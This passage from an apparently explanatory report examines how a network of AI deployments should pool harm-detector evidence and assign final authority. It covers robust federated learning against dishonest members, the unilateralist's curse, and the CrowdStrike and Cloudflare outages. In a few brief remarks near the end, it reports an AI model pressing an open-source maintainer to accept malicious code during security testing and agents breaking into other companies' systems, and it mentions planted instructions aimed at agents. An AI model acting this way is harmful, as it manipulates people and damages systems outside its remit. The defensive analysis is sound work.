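If the pool counts as 10 cases, the firm's estimate is (2 + 3)/50 = 10%. If it counts as 200, the estimate is (2 + 60)/240, or about 26%. Both estimates are weighted averages of the local rate of 5% and the pool's rate of 30%, with the pool's weight equal to M/(m + M). This weight is the **collaboration level**, written λ, and runs from 0 (local data only) to 1 (pool only). Here λ is 0.20 if the pool counts as 10 cases and 0.83 if it counts as 200. λ falls as local cases accumulate, so with 400 reviewed requests the two values would be 0.02 and 0.33.

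M depends on how much the deployments' true rates differ. If those rates have mean p and standard deviation τ, and follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for proportions), then

M = p(1 − p)/τ² − 1

If the mean is 30%, the pool is worth 10 local cases when the spread is 14 percentage points and 200 when the spread is about 3 points. Once the pool's average is known accurately, more cases from other deployments do not raise M, because they add no information about how far the firm is from that average.

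The network can estimate τ from the rates its members observe, after allowing for chance. If 20 deployments had each reviewed 40 requests, their observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 7 points even if every true rate were 30%. An observed standard deviation of 15 points therefore implies that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 13 points. An observed standard deviation of 8 points implies an M of about 180, but 20 deployments are too few to distinguish 8 points from 7, so the true rates might not differ at all.

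Pooling with one other site is worth much less than pooling with many. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?*, a paper on paediatric drug trials, gives the variance of a prediction based on a single earlier study as 2τ² plus that study's sampling variance, where τ is the spread between studies. The τ² counts twice because both the earlier study and the new one may differ from the average. If the spread is 14 points, one other deployment is worth only four or five local cases, even if it has reviewed a million requests.

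### When the local result looks wrong for the pool

The firm's result is also evidence about M. If deployments' rates differed by only 3 points, a site would find 2 or fewer malicious requests in 40 about once in 3,600 times. With a spread of 14 points, it would happen about once in 25 times. An operator who assumed an M of 200 should begin to doubt that the firm belongs with the other deployments.

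Medical statisticians have methods for deciding how much weight to give outside data, because some trials add patients from earlier studies to a small control group. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (Chiam, König and Posch, 2026) compares two of them. *Test-then-pool* tests whether the old and new controls differ, combines them if it finds no difference, and otherwise discards the old ones. The other method gives some initial weight to the assumption that the old data apply and some to the assumption that they are uninformative, then uses the new data to adjust those weights.

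Suppose the firm thinks there is a 90% chance that the pool is relevant and worth 200 cases, and a 10% chance that it is irrelevant. If the pool is irrelevant, the firm considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before it sees its own data. After it finds 2 malicious requests in 40, the chance that the pool is relevant falls to about 8%, and the estimated malicious rate is 9%. If it had found 10 in 40, the chance that the pool is relevant would have been about 97%. The pool therefore has much less influence on the estimate when the local data conflict with it.

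However, the estimate depends on the starting weight. If the firm had given the pool only a 1% chance of being irrelevant, its estimate would have been 16%. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* notes the difficulty of choosing this weight, which depends on how confident the investigators are that the old data are relevant.

The method also needs enough local data to reveal a conflict. If the firm had reviewed only 5 requests and found none malicious, the pool would have kept 90% of the weight and the estimate would have been 28%. *Minimizing control group allocation in randomized trials using dynamic borrowing* found the same limitation in its lung cancer examples.

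Neither method corrects for a pool that someone has chosen to get the answer they want. Chiam and colleagues give the example of three earlier trials with response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Dropping the last trial, which can often be made to look reasonable, lowers the average from 20% to 17.5%. In their simulations, both methods passed on some of this bias. An operator that wants to unblock its agents could do the same by leaving out the deployments with the most attacks, so each deployment should choose its comparison group before looking at any deployment's rates.

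### The best collaboration level when some contributors lie

Partial pooling assumes that the pool's average is honest. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, worked out how far a deployment should reduce λ when it may not be. Their setting is **personalised federated learning**, in which participants train together but each ends up with its own model. Participant i looks for the parameters θ that minimise

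(1 − λ) × Lᵢ(θ) + λ × L_C(θ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on its own data and L_C is the average loss of all the honest participants. Nobody knows who is honest, so the participant has to estimate the second part with a robust aggregation rule.

The simplest case is estimating an average, such as a rate. The participant takes (1 − λ) times its own average plus λ times the robustly combined one. The paper's formula for the best collaboration level is

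λ* = A / [(1 + κ)A + ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² + κΔ²], with A = (1 − 1/(n − f)) × σ²/m

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of participants, and f is the number who may be dishonest.
- m is the number of data points each participant has, and σ² is their variance around that participant's true mean.
- μᵢ is participant i's true mean, and μ̄ is the average of the honest participants' true means.
- Δ² is the average squared distance between the honest participants' true means and μ̄.
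- κ is the error coefficient of the aggregation rule from the definition of (f, κ)-robustness, and is at best f/(n − 2f).

A is essentially the squared error a participant would make by relying on its own data. The other terms in the denominator represent the error from relying on the pool, which arises because the participant may differ from the average and because liars can exploit the differences among honest participants to distort that average.

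The paper's default simulation has 600 participants with 20 data points each, a σ of 15, and true means with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives λ* for a typical participant.

| Dishonest participants among 600 | λ* with 20 local data points | λ* with 200 local data points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 150 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Having ten times the local data reduces λ* far more than 100 liars do. For a typical participant, whose squared distance from μ̄ equals Δ², the formula also simplifies to

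λ* ≈ [(n − 2f)/(n − f)] × [(σ²/m) / (σ²/m + Δ²)]

The second factor is the partial-pooling weight, which counts the pool as σ²/Δ² local cases (about 56 in the simulation). Allowing for liars means multiplying this weight by the first factor, which is 12/16, or 0.75, in the network of 20 with up to 4 liars. If the pool counts as 200 cases, the firm's collaboration level would fall from 0.83 to about 0.63, and its estimate from 26% to 21%. If the pool counts as 10 cases, the estimate would fall only from 10% to 9%.

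λ* minimises the expected squared error exactly when there are no liars. Nobody knows what liars will send, so when some are present λ* instead minimises an upper bound on the error, which assumes the worst they could do under the robustness guarantee. Against a less effective attack, the best λ may be higher. Allouah and colleagues simulated liars who reverse the sign of their reports and found that the best λ in practice followed much the same trends as the formula. With 150 liars, choosing λ well halved the error compared with using local data alone.

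*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) points out that robustness is unachievable if honest participants can differ arbitrarily. So a deployment that cannot limit how different the others are has no guarantee except at λ = 0.

### Detectors trained partly on local data

For a detector that sorts cases into two classes, the paper derives a rougher formula, which leaves out constants and logarithms:

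λ* ≈ [√(D/m) − Φ] / [(f/n) × G²]

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. D measures how complicated the family of possible detectors is, so √(D/m) is roughly the error that comes from learning from m local cases alone. Φ is a limit on how much any one detector's expected loss can differ between local cases and the honest pool's cases. G² limits how much honest participants' gradients disagree, as in the earlier results on training.

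If the local distribution differs from the pool's by more than the local learning error (Φ > √(D/m)), λ* is zero, and the deployment should train alone even if everyone else is honest. A deployment with few cases can still benefit from a pool that matches it rather poorly. Once it has collected four times as many cases, its learning error halves, and the same pool may no longer be worth using.

The formula is a poor guide when there are no liars (f = 0). Its denominator is then zero, so it gives either full collaboration or none, whereas partial pooling nearly always gives something in between. This all-or-nothing result comes from an approximation in the derivation that makes the bound linear in λ in this case.

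Allouah and colleagues tested the idea with 20 participants on a phishing-detection dataset and on images of handwritten digits. In each round, a participant sends its current model to all the others, which return gradients computed on their own data. The participant combines these gradients with a robust rule (mixing followed by the trimmed mean), then updates its model using a weighted average, with weight λ on the combined gradient and 1 − λ on its own. The liars sent gradients pointing the wrong way.

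With nine liars, full collaboration scored below 50% on the participants' own test cases, which is no better than guessing for a yes-or-no question like phishing. Nine in 20 is within the theoretical limit of one half, but κ is then 4.5, so the guarantee is very weak. Reducing λ improved accuracy substantially. When local data were scarce, an intermediate λ did best with three liars, and on the digits with six as well. When participants had more local data, training alone beat full collaboration at a smaller share of liars.

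The participants in these tests differed only in their base rates, the share of their cases that belonged to each class, and a deployment can often correct for that difference without retraining. Deployments that define harm differently would risk more by collaborating. The procedure also requires a lot of communication, since 20 participants must send 380 copies of models in every round, and the paper does not present it as efficient.

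The finding that a sufficiently different pool is useless applies to this way of mixing losses, and other methods may do better when participants are honest. *Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction* (Zhang and Azizan, 2025) describes a method in which each participant adds a correction to the pool's average update. The correction is the participant's own update minus an estimate, from the same local data, of what the pool's update would be. It removes the pool's bias, and much of the random error cancels when participants are similar. Zhang and Azizan prove that, for a class of linear problems, the error is never of a higher order than the error from learning alone. In some cases, a participant unlike all the others can still benefit fully from the group. But their analysis does not include liars, who could corrupt the average that the correction depends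 on.

Any such scheme therefore has to outperform training on local data alone. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) reports that most of the personalised methods it tested did not. Its own method did, by letting each participant vary the pool's influence from round to round and by weighting peers on each example according to their competence. In a harm detector, this would let the hospital rely on the software firm for questions about code but not about patient records.

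### Sharing features and keeping decisions local

A single λ gives the pool the same influence over everything the detector learns. But the school and the security-testing firm could agree on what a password-guessing script looks like and disagree only about whether to block it. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (September 2026), Toso, Anderson and colleagues separate these two tasks within the model. The participants jointly train the layers that turn an input into a list of features. Each participant has its own final layer, or *head*, which turns the features into a decision and never leaves the site.

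In each round, a participant fits its head to local data while keeping the shared layers fixed. It then computes an update to the shared layers that suits the new head and sends only that update to the server, which combines all participants' updates with a robust rule.

This helps against liars because it makes honest updates more alike, and a robust rule's error depends on how much they differ. If the hospital's head can account for what is unusual about the hospital's data, the hospital's update to the shared layers should resemble everyone else's, and the rule is less likely to discard it. Toso and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest updates then differ only because of random error and features that are not yet accurate. The error in the final predictions therefore shrinks towards zero as the rounds and local data increase, whereas a single shared model has a permanent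 error caused by differences between participants.

The assumptions are demanding. Some set of shared features, combined with the right local heads, must fit every honest participant's data. Training must start and stay close to those features, and the share of dishonest participants must be small enough to keep κ below a limit. The part of the error bound that depends only on local data grows with the ratio of shared parameters to local sample size. If the shared part has millions of parameters, the bound is therefore uninformative unless each deployment has millions of cases per round, though the method may work well with far fewer.

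The experiments got good results with much smaller samples than that. In the first, 100 participants each had photographs from only two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and each round included 50 honest participants and 5 liars. Under one of the attacks, a single shared model classified 46% to 47% of the local test images correctly, while shared features with local heads classified about 88.5% correctly. On handwritten characters from different writers, accuracy was 70% to 73% with the single model and about 92% with local heads. With only ten honest participants and five liars per round, local heads were still near 90% accurate.

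Some of the gain on the photographs comes from the design of the test. A participant that knows which two classes it has can score about 50% by guessing between them, which is already better than the shared model. These results show that one model for everyone was a bad choice, but they include no comparison between the method and fully local training.

The third experiment predicted exam scores at 139 schools, with 20 honest participants and 5 liars per round. Local heads reduced the squared error by 3.5% to 17.7%, depending on the attack and the aggregation rule. A network of deployments would probably see gains closer to these, since schools differ by degree and no school is missing 80% of the possible answers.

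This division is attractive for site-specific questions about harm because each operator controls its own definition. But the head can use only what the shared layers pass on. If too few sites have seen attacks on patient records for the shared layers to learn to recognise them, the hospital's head cannot make up for it. The hospital could add a few features of its own, such as whether a program opens patient files.

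### Staying close to the pool, or choosing whom to pool with

*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) keeps a complete local model for each participant but penalises it for moving away from the shared one. Each participant minimises its local loss plus (λ/2) × ‖v − w‖², where v is its own parameters, w is the shared parameters, and λ here is a penalty of zero or more. When estimating an average, a penalty of λ gives the pool a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 1 corresponds to a collaboration level of one half.

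The table shows average accuracy for honest participants on a set of clothing images.

| Attack | Shared model | Local models | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| 80% of participants have random labels | 75.3% | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| 20% send greatly enlarged false updates | 55.1% | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| 50% send greatly enlarged false updates | 27.5% | 87.6% | 87.3% |

Ditto still works when most participants have bad data, because a local model can move away from a ruined shared one, but in the last row it no longer does better than training alone. Ditto can also be combined with robust aggregation. On a harder dataset where 10% of participants sent enlarged updates, limiting update size raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%. Its theory covers only linear problems and attackers who send random noise, as Allouah and colleagues point out, so it offers less assurance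 against a careful attacker.

Clustering methods instead restrict the pool to similar deployments. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) groups participants whose gradients are close and rechecks the grouping at every step. Earlier methods could get stuck after one mistake. In one of the paper's examples, two participants need opposite updates to the same starting model. The updates cancel, so the model never changes and the two stay in one group permanently. The error of the paper's own method rises smoothly with the share of malicious participants, but the method requires well-separated groups. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) avoids fixed groups by using gradients to choose each participant's collaborators during training.

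It can take a lot of data to find out which deployments are similar. Stanković (2026), in *Multifold Confidence Intervals in Collaborative Mean Estimation (ColME) Using Sample Statistics*, studies a scheme that starts by treating all participants as similar and separates two of them once the confidence intervals around their averages no longer overlap. With ordinary 95% intervals, two deployments with harm rates of 5% and 30% would typically separate after about 30 cases each, while rates of 1% and 2% would take about 2,200 cases each. Until then, a deployment with half the harm rate of its neighbours would share their estimate. A dishonest participant can also join a chosen group by reporting similar figures, so similarity should not count as evidence of honesty.

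### Choosing λ in practice

The formula for λ* uses quantities that no deployment observes. One is the distance between a deployment's true rate and the average, and a deployment that knew this would not need the pool. Deployments also have to guess the number of liars, and liars can distort the estimate of how much honest deployments differ. Suppose 20 deployments report rates with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 8 points, which gives the pool the weight of about 180 cases. If one of them changed its report to 100%, the usual calculation would reduce that weight to about 8 cases, and deployments would largely stop using the pool. It is safer to estimate the spread from the range covered by the middle half of the reports, because one extreme report barely changes it.

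A more direct approach is to test several values of λ on local cases whose labels the operator trusts and which were not used for training. The operator builds a version of the detector for each value, say 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and picks the one with the lowest total of missed harms and false blocks, weighted by how serious each error is at that site. Accuracy is a bad criterion because a detector that never raises an alert is 99.98% accurate at a site where 1 request in 5,000 is malicious.

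Li and colleagues did something similar in their experiments. Each participant used its own held-out data to choose its penalty from three values, which were lower if it believed it was facing a strong attack. Participants with fewer than four held-out examples used a fixed value, 0.1 under strong attacks and 1 otherwise. Li and colleagues assumed that participants could tell whether an attack was strong, which a real deployment often can't.

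Each type of harm needs its own λ. The school may have hundreds of local examples of pupils trying to get a tutor to do their homework, and it sets its own rules on this, so λ should be low. It will have very few requests that suggest self-harm, and the signs are probably much the same at other schools, so λ should be high for that harm. A single λ chosen to minimize total loss would mostly reflect whichever harm is most common in the test cases.

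Rare harms provide too few cases to compare settings reliably. Suppose one setting catches 80% of harmful cases and another catches 90%. Even if the better one catches everything the other does, showing the difference reliably takes about 80 harmful cases. At the hospital, where 1 request in 5,000 is malicious, that means reviewing about 400,000 requests. For such harms, the operator can start from the partial-pooling weight, with the spread estimated across the whole network, and multiply it by (n − 2f)/(n − f) to guard against f liars. It should depart from that value only when local evidence is strong. Staged attacks can add test cases, but they measure only how well the detector catches attacks the staff thought of.

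The formula for λ* assumes that the deployment using it is honest and that its data are genuine, but local labels may be wrong too. Suppose an attacker with accounts at the software firm has got 6 malicious requests recorded as harmless, so that the true count is 8 in 40. The firm sees a rate of 5% instead of 20%. With λ at 0.20 its estimate is 10%, and lowering λ further increases the error. Held-out cases from the same records won't reveal this, because a detector that has learned the false labels will score well on them. Testing on those cases will therefore favour a low λ when the firm should be relying more on the pool.

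Carelessness can have the same effect. If staff review only requests that the detector flagged, they never see the fifth of malicious requests that it misses, and a new detector that misses the same ones appears perfect. The held-out cases should therefore include a random sample of unflagged requests, labelled by people who see neither the detector's result nor the pool's. People and accounts that can change training labels should have no access to the held-out cases.

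## When following local judgment makes the network safer or less safe

A well-chosen λ makes each deployment's detector about as accurate as its data allow. A network with twenty accurate detectors can still be insecure, because something harmful that one deployment admits may damage the others. How much authority a local verdict should have therefore depends on whether harm stays at the deployment that admitted it.

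If the school's AI tutor writes a pupil's essay, the damage stays within the school, but a malicious package installed by the software firm's agents can reach many other deployments if it copies itself into the code the firm publishes. Every deployment that uses that code is then at risk. Some harms extend beyond a deployment without any software spreading. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison needs only one deployment to provide them, even if the other 19 refuse.

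### How one member's care affects the others

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models members who each decide how much effort to put into a common system. Member i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. With two members, the expected payoff to member i is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

where F combines the two efforts and P is the probability that the system works at that combined level. Varian compares three forms of F.

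Under *total effort*, F is the sum of the efforts. A detector trained on everyone's labelled attacks roughly fits this case because each new example helps a little, whoever supplies it.

Under *weakest link*, F is the smallest effort. If the agents of all 20 deployments share one password store, an attacker who gets past the most careless deployment has every password, however careful the other 19 are.

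Under *best shot*, F is the largest effort. One thorough analysis of a suspicious package can be enough for everybody, so Akrites can rely on a single response team for flaws in shared software.

In Varian's model, under both total effort and best shot, the member with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. That member does too little because it considers only its own gain. If the hospital investigates its alert about the spreadsheet package and publishes its findings, 19 other deployments benefit, but only the hospital pays. A network that wants members to follow up their own alerts may have to share the cost.

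In a weakest-link system, the member with the least to gain relative to the burden of being careful sets the level of care for everyone, because nobody benefits from being more careful than the least careful member. Adding members makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very burdensome. But if all members are identical, a weakest-link system is as reliable with 100 members as with two. In this model, reliability falls because the network admits careless members, and entry requirements can prevent some of that loss.

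Varian's model lets members choose how careful to be but assumes they judge what they see correctly. Because real deployments sometimes misjudge, adding more members can make the network less safe, even if every member is equally careful.

### When one permission is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether the action is a good idea. The most optimistic member decides the outcome, and in a large group that member has probably overestimated the benefits. The action therefore happens too often, which Bostrom and colleagues call the **unilateralist's curse**. One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them,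 and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting that a few "could do little harm".

In their model, the action has a true value V\*, and each of N members estimates it as V\* plus a random error. Members act if their estimate is positive. Let H(d) be the probability that an error is no larger than d. If V\* is negative, one member acts wrongly with probability p = 1 − H(−V\*), and the probability that at least one of them does is

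1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V\* is −1, p is 16%. The chance that at least one member acts is about 50% with 4 members and 97% with 20.

Suppose each deployment in the network of 20 improves its detector so that it misses 5% of harmful cases instead of 20%, while still flagging 5% of harmless ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one deployment permits a given harmful package falls from 99% to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% through better detectors alone would require each deployment to miss no more than about 1 harmful package in 390.

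*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an extreme case in which one person releases a capable AI agent without safeguards and nobody can regain control of it. The paper supports this with scenarios and acknowledges that early attempts such as ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing. The arithmetic also applies to much smaller harms if a single permission is enough to cause them.

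Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which members in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They suggest several ways to do this.

Members can first share their evidence and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. But sometimes sharing the information is dangerous. For example, deployments can't safely decide whether to release a working jailbreak by circulating it to 20 operators.

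Members who cannot communicate can instead ask what would have to be true for their decision to matter. If the software firm's detector is silent and the firm permits a package, its permission makes a difference only if the other 19 members have refused. Assuming they follow their detectors, 19 detectors have then raised alerts, and the package is almost certainly harmful. The firm should therefore demand much better evidence than a silent detector before it acts alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher the threshold for acting should be when everyone reasons this way. In their example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a sole member should go ahead if it estimates the action's value at anything above 0. The estimate should exceed 0.54 with two members and 1 with four.

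A simpler option is for members to obey the group's decision even when they disagree, or, in the paper's words, to "comply in action, defy in thought". A majority vote among 20 deployments with independent 5% errors would clear a harmful package less than once in a billion times. Correlated errors and coordinated liars make the real figure much higher, for reasons already given, but a majority vote still prevents a single outlier from deciding alone. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. They give reasons for including people who are affected by the action but could not take it themselves, and for excluding a member who intends to ignore the result.

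### Objections to the curse

Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* but doubts that it matters in most of life, because institutions have already adapted to the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since many later tests will check for them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

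The drug example suggests checking whether anything else in a network would catch a mistake after a deployment has given permission. If each deployment first ran new packages on an isolated machine, and this caught 90% of the harmful packages its detector missed, the chance that at least one deployment releases the harm would fall from 64% to about 10%. Instructions for making a poison get no second check, because the user has them as soon as the model answers. Armstrong explicitly exempted the AI of 2016, but agents that can break into other companies' systems, as some did in July 2026, no longer fit that exemption.

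*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, goes further and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to outright punishment, and that another rule against acting alone would mostly hold back progress. Its examples of people who were right to act alone include Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, though they suspect that successful mavericks are easier to remember than unsuccessful ones.

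The historical argument is weak for most permissions in a network of deployments. Tubman and Semmelweis stood to save lives, while the software firm would only gain a spreadsheet reader and could probably find another. The argument about pressure to conform is harder to dismiss. Operators who ignore a shared warning will get the blame if things go wrong, but those who follow it seldom will, so operators may already be too cautious. But an agent with a task to finish has a reason to permit whatever the task needs. Recording every decision to overrule the pool, and later checking how many were right, could show which tendency is stronger.

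A commenter on the essay points out that the model also assumes everyone acts for the common good, which operators often don't. A firm that installs a package gets the whole benefit, while the damage may fall on its customers, so it has a reason to permit more than an impartial member would. This strengthens the case for a restriction, although the excessive permissiveness then comes from self-interest rather than the curse.

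The essay is most persuasive about dissent. It gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. A network also needs dissenting judgments like his. Another commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". For a deployment, this means reporting its own verdict whatever the others say, but not releasing something based on that verdict alone.

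### When one refusal is enough

The same mathematics applies when any member can block something. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can veto a resolution that all the others support. If a single alert blocked a package across the network of 20, and each detector flagged 5% of harmless packages, the network would block 64% of harmless packages.

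Members who can each veto a package should become less willing to block it, and the reasoning mirrors the case of permission. The hospital's veto changes the outcome only if nobody else has objected, which is evidence that the package is harmless. The hospital can still refuse to install the package on its own machines without stopping anyone else, which removes the problem. A network can often avoid vetoes by limiting each deployment's refusal to its own site.

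### When the harm stays local

If a harmful package damages only the deployments that install it, the case for central control is weaker. Suppose the network can either let each deployment follow its own verdict or give them all a shared one. The shared verdict draws on more evidence and misses 2% of harmful packages, while each local verdict misses 5%.

| For each harmful package | Twenty independent local verdicts | One shared verdict |
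|---|---|---|
| Expected number of deployments that admit it | 1 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one admits it | 64% | 2% |
| Chance that all 20 admit it | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 2% |

The shared verdict is better on the first two measures. On the third it is enormously worse, since its mistakes reach everyone at once.

Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on how losses add up. If 20 failures at once are exactly 20 times as bad as one, the shared verdict cuts the expected loss by more than half. More generally, let one failure be a loss of 1 unit and the failure of all 20 a loss of C. If losses from small groups of failures simply add up, the average loss per harmful package is 1 unit with local verdicts and 0.02 × C with the shared verdict. These are equal when C is 50, so the shared verdict is better unless losing all 20 deployments at once is more than 2.5 times as bad as losing them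 one at a time. That could easily be true for hospitals, because a hospital that loses its systems normally relies on its neighbours to take its patients.

The table also doesn't account for attackers who keep submitting new versions of a package until one passes. Separate local verdicts make it easier for them to get into one deployment but harder to get into all 20. If each new version has an independent 2% chance of passing the shared verdict, an attacker needs about 50 versions on average to find one that passes, and that version gets into all 20 deployments. With separate local verdicts, an attacker needs about 20 versions to get past any particular deployment, and about 400 attempts in total to get past all 20 in turn.

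These figures hold only if the local detectors are independent. If all 20 deployments run the same product, their local verdicts are effectively one shared verdict, with a 5% miss rate instead of 2%. Operators who choose local judgment to avoid shared failures therefore also need to use different detectors.

A compromise is to split the 20 deployments into two pools of ten. If each pool still misses 2% and their errors are independent, the expected number of failures stays at 0.4, but the chance that all 20 fail together drops from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2,500. Smaller pools have less evidence, so each would probably miss somewhat more than 2%.

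### One detection file on 8.5 million machines

In July 2024, a shared update from the security company CrowdStrike failed widely across its customers' computers. The company's product, Falcon, runs on these computers and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike regularly updates Falcon with files describing new attack techniques, much as a pool would send out detection rules.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that one type of rule was defined with 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed at first because the early rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value for that input. The program tried to read the missing input, and Windows crashed.

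The file had passed an automated check before release, but the check was also designed for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that staff trusted this check partly because four earlier rules of the same type had worked. Those successes provided no evidence about the fault because none of the four rules used the faulty input.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected.

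Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on American hospitals by repeatedly checking whether their internet-facing services responded. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly concerned patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most affected services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The checks couldn't establish the cause of each outage or whether it harmed patients. However, outages of services that exchange medical records rose to 128 that day, from an average of 6 a day in the preceding two weeks.

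Customers could choose to run an older version of the Falcon program itself, but they had no such control over this kind of file, which described new attacks and went to everyone. CrowdStrike has since let customers decide when and where to install these files too. An operator who delays them is protected from a bad file but goes without new detection rules in the meantime. We can't tell from the incident how many attacks the rapid updates had prevented over the years.

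A fault at the internet company Cloudflare (2025) on 18 November 2025 produced wrong verdicts, whereas CrowdStrike's file crashed machines without giving any. Cloudflare's machine-learning detector scores each visitor to a customer's website to indicate whether it is a bot. A database change made one of the detector's files too large, and Cloudflare distributed the file across its whole network. Many websites returned errors. Websites on an older version of Cloudflare's software kept running, but the detector gave all their traffic a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots turned away many legitimate visitors. Customers on that version who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing. Cloudflare has since decided product by product whether traffic should pass or stop when a component fails.

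### Who gets the last word

A network can give the pool or the deployments the final say, and it can treat permissions differently from refusals. Four rules cover most of the possibilities:

- **The pool binds everyone.** Each deployment does what the shared verdict says.
- **Local judgment always wins.** The shared verdict is only advice.
- **Stricter but not more lenient.** A deployment may refuse what the pool has cleared, but may not permit what the pool has blocked.
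- **Leniency needs a second approval.** A deployment may refuse freely, but to permit what the pool has blocked it needs the agreement of a second reviewer.

The table compares them in the network of 20. Local verdicts are wrong 5% of the time and the pool is wrong 2% of the time, for both harmful and harmless packages. Each deployment has its own second reviewer, who is wrong 5% of the time, and all errors are independent. Under local judgment, each deployment follows its own detector and ignores the advice. The last two columns assume that an attacker controls the shared verdict.

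| Rule | Deployments admitting a harmful package (average) | Chance that at least one does | Harmless packages blocked at each site | Deployments admitting it if the pool falsely reports "safe" | Harmless packages blocked if the pool falsely reports "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool binds everyone | 0.4 | 2% | 2% | 20 | 100% |
| Local always wins | 1 | 64% | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| Stricter but not more lenient | 0.02 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 1 | 100% |
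| Leniency needs second approval | 0.07 | 6% | 5.1% | 1 | 10% |

If *the pool binds everyone*, the author of a malicious package has the most to gain from corrupting the pool, because one false "safe" verdict opens all 20 deployments to the package. A vendor could also use false reports to have a competitor's product blocked everywhere. A majority can abuse this rule even without false reports. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) warns that conformity may strengthen groups that are already powerful, and gives the example of a criminal cartel that society would prefer to see fall apart. If three large vendors supplied most of a pool's reports, a binding verdict would let them decide which software everyone else could run. The rule also gives wrong answers to site-specific questions, for instance by forbidding the security-testing firm to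 write the password scripts its clients hired it to run.

If local judgment always overrides the shared verdict, false reports have little effect. Attackers will instead look for the most lenient deployment, or make one lenient by stealing an operator's account or planting instructions where its agents will read them. When harm spreads from one deployment to the rest, the whole network is only as safe as its most lenient deployment.

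If deployments may be *stricter but not more lenient* than the pool, an attacker has to fool both the pool and a local detector to get a harmful package in. This gives the best protection against missed harm of any option in the table. It resembles the legal remedy Varian recommends for weakest-link systems, a standard of due care with liability for anyone who falls below it. Varian shows that making a careless member pay for the others' losses without such a standard does not generally produce the right level of care.

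This rule is vulnerable to false alarms, because no deployment can overrule one. An extortionist could threaten to have a company's software blocked unless it paid. False alarms can also let attackers in. Suppose the hospital needs an update that fixes a software flaw, and an attacker gets the pool to label the update malicious. Every deployment must then keep the flawed version, which the attacker already knows how to exploit. A network that uses this rule should require strong evidence before the pool blocks anything, and even stronger evidence before it blocks a security update.

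Under the rule *leniency needs a second approval*, a false "harmful" verdict blocks only about 10% of harmless packages at each site, because the local operator and a reviewer can together release the rest. The rule also suits site-specific questions. For example, a reviewer can check whether the testing firm has a signed contract for the system it wants to attack, which can't be learned by counting reports.

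Attackers will therefore concentrate on the reviewers. An operator who can choose among reviewers may keep asking until one agrees. If every deployment could ask any of the other 19 to review its case, and each relied on its own detector, the chance that a harmful package got in somewhere would rise from 6% to 27%. The network should assign reviewers that use a different detector from the deployment asking. Reviewers also come under pressure. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that during cybersecurity testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressed the volunteer maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

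The second-approval rule looks like the best default for packages because it does fairly well in every column. The stricter-but-not-more-lenient rule is better when one permission would irreversibly release something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, because even a 6% chance of release is too high and a false refusal does relatively little harm. The ranking could change with other error rates. If reviewers approved nearly everything, the second-approval rule would amount to always following local judgment.

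### How damage spreads from one agent to others

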